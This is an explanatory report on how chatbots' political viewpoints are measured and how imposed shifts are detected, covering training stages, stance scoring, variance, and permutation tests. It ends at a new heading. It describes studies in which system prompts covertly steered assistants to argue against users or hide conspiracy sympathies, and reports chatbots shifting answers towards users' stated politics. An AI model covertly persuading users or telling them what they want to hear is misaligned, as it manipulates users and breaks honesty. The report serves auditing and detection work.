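# The Stability of a Language Model's Expressed Values under System Prompts, Data Selection and Fine-Tuning

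## What an expressed value is and how a person's views can enter a chatbot

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers fit its billions of internal numbers, called weights, to a very large body of writing, then train it further until it answers questions as an assistant would. Companies have built chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok around these models. People ask them about topics such as abortion and immigration, and the answers often lean one way. A model's *expressed value* on a topic is its average tendency to support, oppose or stay neutral, measured over many questions and many answers. The term refers only to the model's output, whether or not the model has inner beliefs.

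Some of that lean arises by accident from the text and raters the developer used. An *imposed viewpoint* is an expressed value that someone put into the chatbot deliberately. Telling the two apart in a deployed chatbot first requires knowing whether its viewpoint has shifted, by which route the shift entered, and whether it will last.

### The model and the product

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) uses "model" to mean only the trained weights. Users talk to a larger system, which also includes the filters, servers and system prompt that a company adds. A *system prompt* is the instructions that the operator places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Developers and researchers can also reach a model through an API, an interface for programmers, which often runs without the consumer product's system prompt and filters. A test through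 the API may therefore miss a slant that every app user sees.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes how DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, has political censorship in both its official app and its weights. In the app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. A person who runs the downloaded weights avoids those filters but not the censorship the model learned in training. Independent groups have reduced this learned censorship by training the model again on factual answers or by editing the weights. Lin's general point is that fine-tuning alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so nobody can remove it to uncover a neutral model underneath. The model wasn't neutral before fine-tuning either, since the original training text had its own norms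 and omissions.

### From raw text to assistant

*Pretraining* is the first and longest stage. The model receives sequences of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the training software adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token better. Most companies say little about this work, but the Allen Institute for AI documented every stage of its own models in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). It pretrained the larger one, with 32 billion weights, on about 5.5 trillion tokens.

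*Midtraining* continues this on a smaller and more selective mix, which for Olmo 3 is 100 billion tokens per run. The word has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and the assistant stages, and notes that the mix often includes text laid out as instructions. The ordinary documents in the mix matter most for viewpoints, because an article or essay can carry a view without showing the model a question and its answer.

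At this point, a model still only continues text. In Timoneda's example, a model asked for the capital of France may well produce another quiz question, about Germany. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) teaches the model to answer by training it on example questions paired with the answers the developer wants. A few thousand pairs can be enough, even for subjects the pairs don't cover. If some of the pairs concern contested questions, they also teach the model what to say about them.

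*Preference optimisation* comes next and makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. In the classic version, the model writes several answers to each prompt and human annotators rank them. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, compare three methods:

- PPO trains a second model to predict the annotators' preferences, then adjusts the chatbot to score well on that prediction, with a penalty for straying far from its starting point.
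- DPO drops the second model. It directly raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model.
- SimPO drops the starting model from the comparison too, and pushes the chosen answer ahead of the rejected one by a fixed margin.

Many developers add a last round of reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check, such as mathematics problems.

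### From a question to one answer

When a user types a question, the product combines the system prompt, the conversation so far and any web pages its search tool has fetched. The model uses this text to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

It usually picks partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. If the model gives token *i* a raw score zᵢ, then at temperature τ the probability of choosing it is

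pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose that at τ = 1 an answer opens with "Yes" 80% of the time and "No" 20%. At τ = 0.7 the split becomes roughly 88 to 12, and close to zero the answer is almost always "Yes". *Sampling variation* is the name for the differences this produces between answers to the same question. A screenshot of a single surprising "No" may show nothing more than the 12% draw.

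### Defining and computing an expressed value

A *stance* is the position taken in one answer to one question. Bhatia and colleagues define a model's value on a topic as the expected stance over all the topic's questions and all the answers that the model might give. In symbols, for a model θ and a topic T,

v(T) = E [ p(s | x, y, T) ], for s = support, neutral, oppose

Here x is a question about the topic, y is an answer the model generates for x, and p is the probability that y has stance s. E is the average over questions and answers. The result is three numbers that add up to one.

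Nobody can collect every possible answer, so the researchers estimated the average. They took 50 questions on each of 11 topics and sampled five answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7. A *judge model*, OpenAI's GPT-4o, then scored every answer, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each of the three labels. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with the judge on 92% of them.

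An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. The topic is immigration. Question 1 is "Should we stop immigration?" and question 2 is "Should the state pay for newcomers' language classes?" Each cell gives the judge's probabilities for support, neutral and oppose, in that order.

| Answer | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 / 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.9 / 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 / 0.2 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.6 / 0.1 |
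| 3 | 0.2 / 0.8 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.8 / 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.7 / 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0.0 |
| 5 | 0.4 / 0.5 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.7 / 0.2 |
| Average | 0.60 / 0.36 / 0.04 | 0.20 / 0.70 / 0.10 |

The expressed value is the average of the bottom row, which is 0.40 support, 0.53 neutral and 0.07 oppose. The judge scores each answer by its stance on the topic, regardless of the question's direction, so a "no" to question 1 counts as support for immigration. Someone who saw only the first answer to that question would have thought the model firmly supported immigration.

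The definition has some limitations. The figure depends on the set of questions as well as the model, so dropping question 2 raises support to 0.60 with no change in the weights. An even split between support and oppose could come from a model that wavers on every question, or from one that firmly supports half the proposals and firmly opposes the rest. A single score for an average user also doesn't show whether the model answers different users differently. In Timoneda's scripted conversations about abortion, Grok moved towards conservative users but did not do the same for liberals.

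### The routes and the people who control them

A *route* is the point at which a person's view enters a chatbot. The table lists the times Ettinger and colleagues report for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, on up to 1,024 processors.

| Route | Who controls it | How fast it can change | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Data team, suppliers of text | About 45 days | Usually little; everything for Olmo 3 |
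| Midtraining data | Data team, suppliers of text | About 1.5 days | Usually little; everything for Olmo 3 |
| SFT examples | Staff or contractors who write and select them | About 2 days | Usually little; everything for Olmo 3 |
| Preference training | Authors of rating guidelines, raters | Under a day for one set of DPO runs; about 5 days for reinforcement learning | Some guidelines, seldom the ratings |
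| System prompt | Staff with access to it | Minutes, with no training | Some companies publish part of it |
| Search sources | Search team, and anyone whose pages the search finds | Minutes to days, with no training | Cited pages, where the product lists them |

Once a base model exists, retraining it to answer differently is cheap. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts about 1.12 million processor-hours for the shared base of the larger Olmo 3 and 7,128 for the final runs that turned it into an ordinary assistant. Those final runs used 0.6% as many hours as the base and would cost about $14,000 at the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. The full cost is more than ten times larger, because trial runs used over 91% of the computing at each of these later stages. The version that reasons at length before it answers also took far longer to train,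 at about 97,000 processor-hours. Commercial models are bigger than Olmo 3, so these figures don't carry over directly, but a company that wants different answers has little reason to start again from pretraining.

The company's owner has the widest reach, because they can order a change at any of these points and choose who makes it. A staff member with access to the system prompt can change it without an order. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed one episode of strange answers from Grok on an unauthorised edit that bypassed its review process at about 3:15 one morning in May 2025, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*.

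The people who write rating guidelines influence a model more slowly and less visibly. They decide which political questions have a right answer, which are matters of opinion and whose views deserve a hearing. Annotators then apply those decisions, mixed with their own judgment, to tens of thousands of prompts. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their general rules of conduct for their models, so outsiders can inspect part of this process. The influence of data suppliers is harder to see. A supplier may be a contractor or, increasingly, another language model. The Olmo 3 team, for example, generated synthetic examples for fine-tuning and preference training. The new model could then pick up the generating model's lean without anyone having chosen it.

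System prompts should be the easiest route to inspect, but sources disagree about which companies publish them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credits Anthropic and xAI with publishing theirs and finds no transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat products, although xAI still had a public repository of Grok prompts that year. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as publishing. In July 2025, Willison pointed out that a line xAI blamed for antisemitic answers did not appear in the history of its published prompts. Anthropic's disclosure is also partial, since its *System prompts* page gives one version for current models, used in some chats with web search off, and states that other chats use unpublished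 versions.

Even less is on record about the training routes. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives OpenAI, Google and xAI no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Timoneda concludes that an outside observer usually cannot tell which step produced a given behaviour. The table is better read as a list of possible causes, which tests can narrow down.

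### What a slanted chatbot does to its users

A chatbot can express a viewpoint without changing anyone's mind, though chatbots are persuasive when they argue openly. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, mainly because the systems gave people more information faster.

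Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion in everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot service, had people use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had a system prompt telling it to argue against the user's own position on universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and one of these finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their position.

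Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, those effects would equal 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added news stories and conversation starters to create openings. Participants whose habits gave the assistant more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their attitudes moved no further. Users rated the slanted assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

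The gap between 1 and 21 probably overstates the difference somewhat, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately after it ended. They also tested only one issue, on which few Americans hold firm views, used a deliberately restrained instruction and did not change the model's training. A side experiment by Velez and colleagues is closer to the case of a user who asks directly about a contested subject. They paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant instructed to present it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations compared with a balanced assistant, and 0.101 of that remained three weeks later.

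Covert persuasion also has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so an outsider who asks it the same questions every month could detect a shift, provided they can tell a real change from sampling variation.

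## Measuring a chatbot's viewpoint and how much its answers vary on their own

A baseline is a set of answers collected before testing for a change, along with a record of how much those answers vary when nothing has changed. Building one means deciding what to ask, how to score the replies and how many to collect. Each decision can affect the measured viewpoint, so a later measurement is comparable only if all three stay the same.

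### What to ask

Forced-choice questionnaires require the fewest resources. The best known is the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements with four possible answers each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It converts the answers into an economic score and a social score, both between −10 and +10. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, submitted 372 random sets of answers to the test's website and worked out the scoring rule from the results. Under this rule, a program that always picks the first option, regardless of the statement, gets a social score of +4.36, which is well into the authoritarian range.

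Rotating the order of the options and their labels removes this error. But a model that answers by position or at random then scores in the centre and looks moderate. The smallest of the eight models in the study split its answers evenly between the two sides even when prompted to play a committed partisan, which suggests that it wasn't responding to the statements at all.

Open questions are closer to what people type, but their wording can carry a slant. Many studies generate them by filling a template such as "What is your opinion on X?" with a phrase for each topic. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, compared 2,700 templated prompts with 2,700 that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote more freely, using real user prompts as examples. Both sets covered six topics, three kinds of task, and users who were neutral or favoured one side. Three judge models scored GPT-5.4 mini's answers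 from −2 to +2.

On neutral requests for information about climate change, the templated prompts gave a lean of 1.63 towards climate urgency, compared with 0.39 for the synthetic ones. Across all 18 neutral settings, the templated results were on average 0.48 from the midpoint and the synthetic results 0.07. Climate change and the war in Ukraine account for 85% of this gap, which Chalkidis attributes mainly to the phrases inserted into the templates. For example, "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine" can suggest that the invasion was unjustified. Human annotators found the synthetic prompts about as plausible as prompts from real chat logs, and the templated ones less plausible. This favours the synthetic prompts, though there is no true value to check either result against.

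Requests for information or an opinion reveal more about a chatbot's viewpoint than requests for help writing something one-sided. GPT-5.4 mini usually wrote the one-sided text when users asked for it, so those answers mostly measured compliance.

The language and context of a question can change the stance a model takes. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, many of them international disputes such as Kashmir and Crimea. They asked each question directly, then with an argument against the model's first answer, with arguments for both sides, and in a reversed form. For 18 issues they also used the languages of the countries involved. Mistral-7B changed its stance on 19 of the 24 issues and Grok-3-mini on five. The stance never changed in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue.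 Translation had the largest effect, and models tended to favour the side whose language the prompt used.

These counts mix several kinds of variation. For each method, the researchers used three wordings and collected one answer to each at a temperature of 0.9, so some of the changes may come from random sampling. Some reversed questions also aren't true opposites, since a model can say without contradiction that both Palestinians and Israelis are entitled to their land. Many prompts offered only two sides, which helps explain why the models nearly always picked one.

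Answer length is another choice to settle in advance. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, found only a weak correlation between the values that five small open models favoured in short decisions and those they favoured in long answers. The method may explain part of the mismatch, because the researchers inferred values from the model's choice in the short answers and from the order of its arguments in the long ones. Still, results from a test that caps answers at a sentence or two may be a poor guide to the several paragraphs a user normally gets.

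### Scoring the answers and counting the refusals

Open-ended answers need a judge to score them, and judge models can agree with one another and still be wrong. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) had three judges score a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced answer on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). The judges clearly separated the three answers, with average scores of 50.1 for the left-leaning one, −62.3 for the right-leaning one and 15.5 for the balanced one. But the balanced answer should have scored about zero, and all three judges placed it on the left. Scoring answers with a known slant is an easy way to find such an offset.

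AI judges look less accurate when compared with humans than when compared with each other. Timoneda used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges, and their scores correlated at 0.92. On a sample of 700, their scores correlated with a human coder's at 0.74, and 78% were within one point of the human's on a scale of 0 to 10.

Chalkidis excluded refusals, which made up 5% of responses to templated prompts and 2% of responses to synthetic ones, while other researchers score refusals at the midpoint of the scale. The choice hardly matters when refusals are this rare, but on some topics chatbots refuse most of the time. If a chatbot refuses 85% of the time and scores 2 out of 10 otherwise, counting each refusal as a 5 gives an average of 4.55, which looks almost neutral.

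An average of 5 could describe a system that refuses everyone, one that always recommends a compromise, or one that tells liberals and conservatives what each wants to hear. Timoneda therefore reports refusals separately, and defines them broadly to include replies that set out both sides without endorsing either. A reply that endorses a compromise counts as a position.

### Splitting the variation among its sources

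Variance is the average squared distance of a set of scores from their mean. Debevc and colleagues split it with a standard identity:

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

Here C is the score and s is the exact set-up, including the wording and language. The first term is how much answers vary when the set-up stays the same. The second is how much the average answer changes between set-ups. The researchers divide this second term among the individual factors and a remainder.

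An example with invented numbers extends this to five sources. A tester asks two questions about abortion, each in two wordings, on behalf of a liberal and a conservative user. Each cell averages many answers on a scale from 0 (most restrictive) to 10 (most permissive).

| | Liberal user | Conservative user |
|---|---|---|
| Question A, wording 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Question A, wording 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Question B, wording 1 | 6 | 3 |
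| Question B, wording 2 | 5 | 2 |

The overall mean is 5. The liberal column averages 6.5 and the conservative column 3.5, each 1.5 away from the mean, so user identity contributes 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance. The two questions average 6 and 4, so the choice of question contributes 1. The two wordings average 5.5 and 4.5, so wording contributes 0.25.

Suppose also that within every cell, half the answers score one point above the cell's average and half score one point below. Sampling then adds 1 to the variance. Finally, suppose two judges score every answer and one always gives a point more than the other. Each judge is half a point from their shared average, which adds 0.25.

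| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| User identity | 2.25 | 47% |
| Question | 1.00 | 21% |
| Sampling | 1.00 | 21% |
| Wording | 0.25 | 5% |
| Judge | 0.25 | 5% |
| Total | 4.75 | |

The split helps the tester decide how to use a limited number of answers. Suppose the tester can collect 100 answers, with one type of user and one judge, and draws the questions and wordings at random from those people might use. Asking one question in one wording 100 times gives the estimated average a variance of 1 + 0.25 + 1/100 = 1.26, or a typical error of about 1.1 points. Asking 50 questions once in each of two wordings reduces the variance to 1/50 + 0.25/100 + 1/100 = 0.0325, or a typical error of about 0.18 points. More repeats can't make up for a narrow set of questions, and neither plan removes the judge's half-point offset. To compare two dates, the tester can use the same questions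 and wordings both times, so that most of their contribution to the error cancels out.

Wording often affects scores more than the sampling settings do. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) varied both in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*. They found that settings such as temperature barely changed the scores of small open models, while wording changed them strongly, especially on the economic axis. Debevc and colleagues used 300 set-ups per model and condition and found that switching among 14 languages often moved scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scale.

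Lowering the temperature reduces sampling variation but may not make a chatbot's scores more stable overall. For the larger models Debevc and colleagues tested, total variation stayed roughly flat as temperature fell, because the models favored their top answers more strongly, which made the scores more sensitive to small changes in the prompt. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) also points out that the single most probable answer, which a temperature of zero selects, may be untypical of what users receive. A baseline for a deployed chatbot should use the same settings as the product.

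Answers also vary with earlier turns of the conversation. Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, ran each test ten times on four models and found that their initial positions were fairly consistent, but that an argument in the prompt shifted answers in its direction. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) found that GPT-4o was highly sensitive to a user's stated political affiliation.

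### Six systems and 7,500 conversations

The main variable in Timoneda's preregistered experiment was the user's politics. The experiment covered six systems and five topics: abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a harmless control, pineapple on pizza. In each conversation, a scripted user either revealed a randomly assigned view through small talk or revealed none, then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. The experiment included 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and type of user.

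On abortion, 0 means illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases. The averages in the table leave out refusals.

| System | Answers refused | Highest and lowest average among user groups | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 8.40 and 4.82 | Answered nearly everyone and moved towards the user |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate on average | Took a position in 35% of answers to strong conservatives and 3% to everyone else |
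| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 4.05 and 0.07 | Agreed with conservatives, gave liberals middling answers |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 8.21 and 0.09 | Seldom answered, but moved furthest towards the user |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 8.35 and 6.65 | Seldom answered, leaned liberal for everyone |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | None | Refused everyone |

GPT's result is the firmest. For the others, the averages are based on between 65 and 178 answers, and the users who got an answer may differ from those who didn't. When Timoneda gave every refusal the extreme score that would most weaken the pattern, only GPT's pattern held on abortion. That test is very harsh, and most of the patterns held under a milder one, although Claude's did not.

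A refusal also came late in the conversation, after DeepSeek had responded to the user's opening remarks. Its replies to the last of these remarks averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals. Grok, by contrast, argued with strong liberals, and its last reply to them averaged 3.49.

Some models behaved differently on the two contested topics. On Catalan independence, GPT, Mistral and Gemma behaved as they had on abortion. Claude refused 96% of the time, with no difference between users. DeepSeek answered readily and agreed with most users, while Grok leaned towards keeping Spain united whoever asked.

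On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral stated the scientific consensus to everyone. Gemma also stated it when it took a position, but it took one in only 52% to 58% of its replies to sceptics. Grok's answers scored 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the consensus when it had no information about the user, and 6.78 when the user was a strong sceptic. Grok sided outright with sceptics in roughly a quarter of its answers to them.

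All six systems condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathized with it, and all six moved towards the user's taste in pizza. The pizza result shows that even Gemma can follow a user's opinion, so its silence on abortion isn't a lack of ability. Users in the abortion conversations also asked about gun control, and only Grok's answers on gun control followed the views the user had expressed on abortion.

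Timoneda reached GPT, Claude and Grok through their APIs and ran the other three locally, so the results don't cover the consumer apps.

### Two releases of Grok with nearly the same average

Timoneda had also run the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before the main test of Grok 4.3. With every refusal scored as a 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72. These averages alone would suggest a small move to the right.

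The underlying answers had changed much more. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers until the user pressed a second time. It then took a position with 56% of strong liberals and 68% of moderate liberals, but with very few strong conservatives. When it took a position, it agreed with the user, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives.

Grok 4.3 took positions from the first question and answered conservatives more often than its predecessor had. It still moved towards their views, averaging 3.58 with moderate conservatives and 0.83 with strong ones. But it had stopped agreeing with liberals, and its answers to them now averaged between 3.9 and 4.7. Because of the refusals, this change barely showed in the average.

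The February data were not part of the preregistered plan, and this comparison relies on a single judge, GPT-5.5. Some groups also contain very few answers. Grok 3, for example, took a position with strong conservatives only twice. The change for liberals is large enough that these weaknesses probably don't explain it, but the data can't show whether xAI intended it. Nobody can rerun the Grok 3 half of the comparison because that model is no longer available. Comparisons of this kind require saving full conversations while each model can still be used.

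### Whether models have stable views at all

Some researchers doubt that questionnaires measure any viewpoint in a model. Kamal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Röttger and colleagues, which showed that models' answers flipped when the Political Compass Test forced them to choose an option, and changed again with small rewordings or open-ended questions. In their own experiments, Kamal and colleagues fine-tuned small models on eight datasets, half of them political and half neutral, and the neutral datasets shifted the scores about as often as the political ones. Training on neutral material such as mathematical formulae shouldn't change a political viewpoint, so the scores probably reflect something besides political content.

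The overall viewpoint measured can also depend on the test used. Timoneda cites work by Barmettler in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referenda.

The best evidence on the other side is "Utility Engineering", a 2025 paper by Mazeika and colleagues. They showed models pairs of outcomes, one of which might be a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which was preferable. They then tried to assign each outcome a number, called its utility, such that the model usually chose the outcome with the higher number. One set of numbers fitted the choices well, and the fit improved in larger models. The choices were also mostly transitive, meaning that a model that preferred A to B and B to C usually preferred A to C.

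*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models and four subjects, including policy. The fitted numbers predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject. Random answers could not be predicted this accurately. Studies using ordinary questions also provide some support. *MillStone* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which models with at least 34 billion weights gave consistent value judgments across rewordings, languages and question types, and were sometimes more consistent than people.

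Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, reply that a ranking can fit a fixed list of outcomes and still fail on new ones. They took 100 of the outcomes from "Utility Engineering", wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, and had models choose between each of the seven versions and 30 fixed alternatives. A model with coherent preferences should choose a stronger version at least as often as a weaker one. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4's choices followed this order in 41.3% of comparisons. With reasoning on, they followed it in 58.6%, compared with 74.3% for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

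This test is strict because one small dip anywhere along the seven steps counts as a failure, so a model that fails half the time may still prefer the stronger versions overall. But the result weakens the claim that coherence simply grows with a model's size.

The preferences a model states may also predict its actions poorly. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty predicted their actions substantially better than stated preferences did. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites an attempt by Zhou and Ackerman to improve models' work by using their preferences as incentives, which had no reliable effect. A baseline that includes some practical tasks, such as summarising a debate, is safer than one that only asks for opinions.

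The two camps' findings can both be true, because a model can rank outcomes consistently in one format and still give different answers in another. The results of Debevc and colleagues fit both findings. Changing the language moved scores by a fraction of a point, but a model playing a left-wing libertarian stayed closer to the left-libertarian corner than to the opposite one in every language. Larger unprompted models also leaned left more consistently from statement to statement. In the largest Gemma model, 71% of answers to the economic statements pointed left, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

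A large model's average political lean recurs across many questions and wordings, but its exact position on a political map depends heavily on the test. For someone checking a deployed chatbot, a baseline is therefore much better for detecting a change in lean than for deciding whether the chatbot is truly centrist. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) similarly argues that significance tests need to give stable results across equivalent wordings.

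### Tests by developers and newspapers

OpenAI published a political bias test in October 2025, and Anthropic published one in November. OpenAI's test uses about 500 prompts written with five different political slants and grades the answers for bias, according to Timoneda. Varying the slant can reveal whether a loaded question changes the answer. Anthropic's test uses paired prompts that ask for opposing positions and checks whether the model treats both requests alike.

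Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"* reports that, under Anthropic's method, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96%, two Claude models 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. A high score means that the model helps both sides about equally well. It doesn't show which side the model takes when asked for its own view, since a chatbot with an imposed opinion could still write good essays for both sides.

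Both tests consist of single questions and answers, so neither measures how a chatbot responds once it has learned the user's politics. Timoneda found that later models from both companies responded differently to liberal and conservative users. GPT moved much further towards liberal users than conservative ones on abortion, and Claude took positions mainly with conservative users.

In June 2026, the *Washington Post* tested chatbots on more than two dozen questions adapted from researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, who had designed them to resemble what people ask (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides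 in 93% of its answers. Arya, a model from the right-wing platform Gab, gave only left-leaning arguments in 50% of its answers, so a company's political branding is not a reliable guide to how its model answers.

AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* explains that the newspaper used APIs with no personalisation and limited answers to 30 words, which left little room to present a second side. This may help explain why Claude Opus 4.8's results here differ so much from those of the system that declined to take a position in 92% of its abortion answers to Timoneda, although the topics and scoring rules also differed. The contrast is even sharper for Grok 4.3, which leaned left more often than right in the newspaper's test but almost never gave a liberal answer on abortion in Timoneda's conversations.

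Grok departed from its overall figure on trans rights, where it took an exclusively right-leaning position. This matched Musk's public stance, and The Decoder reads it as a sign of deliberate intervention. One topic is weak evidence for that, but a viewpoint imposed on a single subject would look like this, and it would barely change a total across two dozen questions.

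## Testing whether a viewpoint has shifted or the answers merely varied

Two sets of answers from a chatbot almost never match, because of sampling variation. To show that a viewpoint has shifted, a tester has to find a larger difference between the old and new answers than would be expected between two sets from the same version. A *permutation test* checks this by shuffling the labels "old" and "new" among the answers many times and measuring the difference each time, which shows how large a difference chance alone produces.

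Kröger and Barkett (2025) used such a test in *Don't Change My View* to look for religious and political slant. They adapted it from Prompt Detective, a method Levin and colleagues published in 2025 for detecting whether someone had copied a company's secret system prompt. The test needs only the text of the answers, so it works on chatbots whose weights and instructions are secret.

### How the permutation test works

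1. Choose *n* questions on the topic and put each one to both versions *k* times.
2. Turn every answer into a vector with an embedding model, a program that converts a text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Average the vectors for each version to get μ₁ and μ₂, and compute their cosine similarity, s = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (‖μ₁‖ ‖μ₂‖). It equals 1 when the two averages point the same way and falls as they diverge.
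4. For each question, pool the 2*k* vectors, shuffle them and deal them back into two groups of *k*. Then recompute the averages and the similarity.
5. Repeat step 4 many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a similarity as low as the real one or lower. If it is below a threshold chosen in advance, usually 5%, conclude that the versions differ.

If the two versions are identical, the labels are arbitrary and the real similarity should look like any of the shuffled ones. Shuffling labels within each question keeps the same mix of questions in both groups. Answers about school prayer and inequality have very different vectors whichever version wrote them, so shuffling across questions would add differences unrelated to the version.

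An invented example with yes-or-no answers instead of vectors is small enough to work out in full.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 of 3 answers support | 3 of 3 support |
| Question 2 | 0 of 3 support | 2 of 3 support |

Support has risen from one answer in six to five in six. There are 20 ways to split six answers into an old and a new group of three, so the two questions allow 20 × 20 = 400 splits. Sixteen of these put five supporting answers in the new group, another 16 put five in the old group, and none gives a larger gap. The p-value is therefore 32/400 = 0.08, which is above the 5% threshold. Chance alone can produce a gap this large about one time in 12, even though it would look overwhelming in a few screenshots. With more answers, there are too many splits to list, so software tries a few thousand at random.

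### What the test detected

Kröger and Barkett simulated a shift in viewpoint by editing the system prompt. For each experiment, GPT-4o wrote five open questions, such as whether religious traditions should influence national laws. Most comparisons paired the original prompt with a slanted one, and the rest used the same prompt twice.

In the religious experiment, the slanted prompt openly gave the model one of 20 worldviews, such as that of a Christian who believed in the truth of the Bible. In the conspiracy experiment, the prompt told the model to sympathise with one of 20 conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA staged the Moon landing, and to let this guide its answers without mentioning it. The questions covered general politics and did not refer to the theories.

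| Experiment | Model | Changed pairs detected | False alarms on unchanged pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 95% |
| Religion | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 95% |
| Religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 | 98% |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 | 100% |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 99% |
| Conspiracy | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 | 98% |
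| Grok 4's real prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 | 100% |

Across all seven rows, the test raised five false alarms on 196 unchanged pairs (2.6%), within the 5% that the threshold allows.

The Grok experiment used the long system prompt that xAI published, and the test got all 50 comparisons right. But all 37 changed pairs involved the same edit, which Kröger and Barkett wrote by hand to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The result shows that the test catches this edit reliably, but provides little evidence about other edits. The edit was also fairly heavy, adding instructions in several places, including one to judge media sources against "biblical values".

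A larger gap in the evidence is that every unchanged pair used two identical prompts. The experiments never included a harmless edit, such as a line asking for a friendlier tone, so they can't show whether the test distinguishes a slanted instruction from a harmless one. It probably doesn't, since Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt can produce a detectable difference. Some of the conspiracy prompts also cast the model as a trusted member of a close-knit community, which could change its style even without any political content.

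Kröger and Barkett do not report how many answers they collected per question, so a tester can't learn from their results how many are needed. They also tested only changes to the system prompt, not to training or search sources.

### Testing for a change in stance

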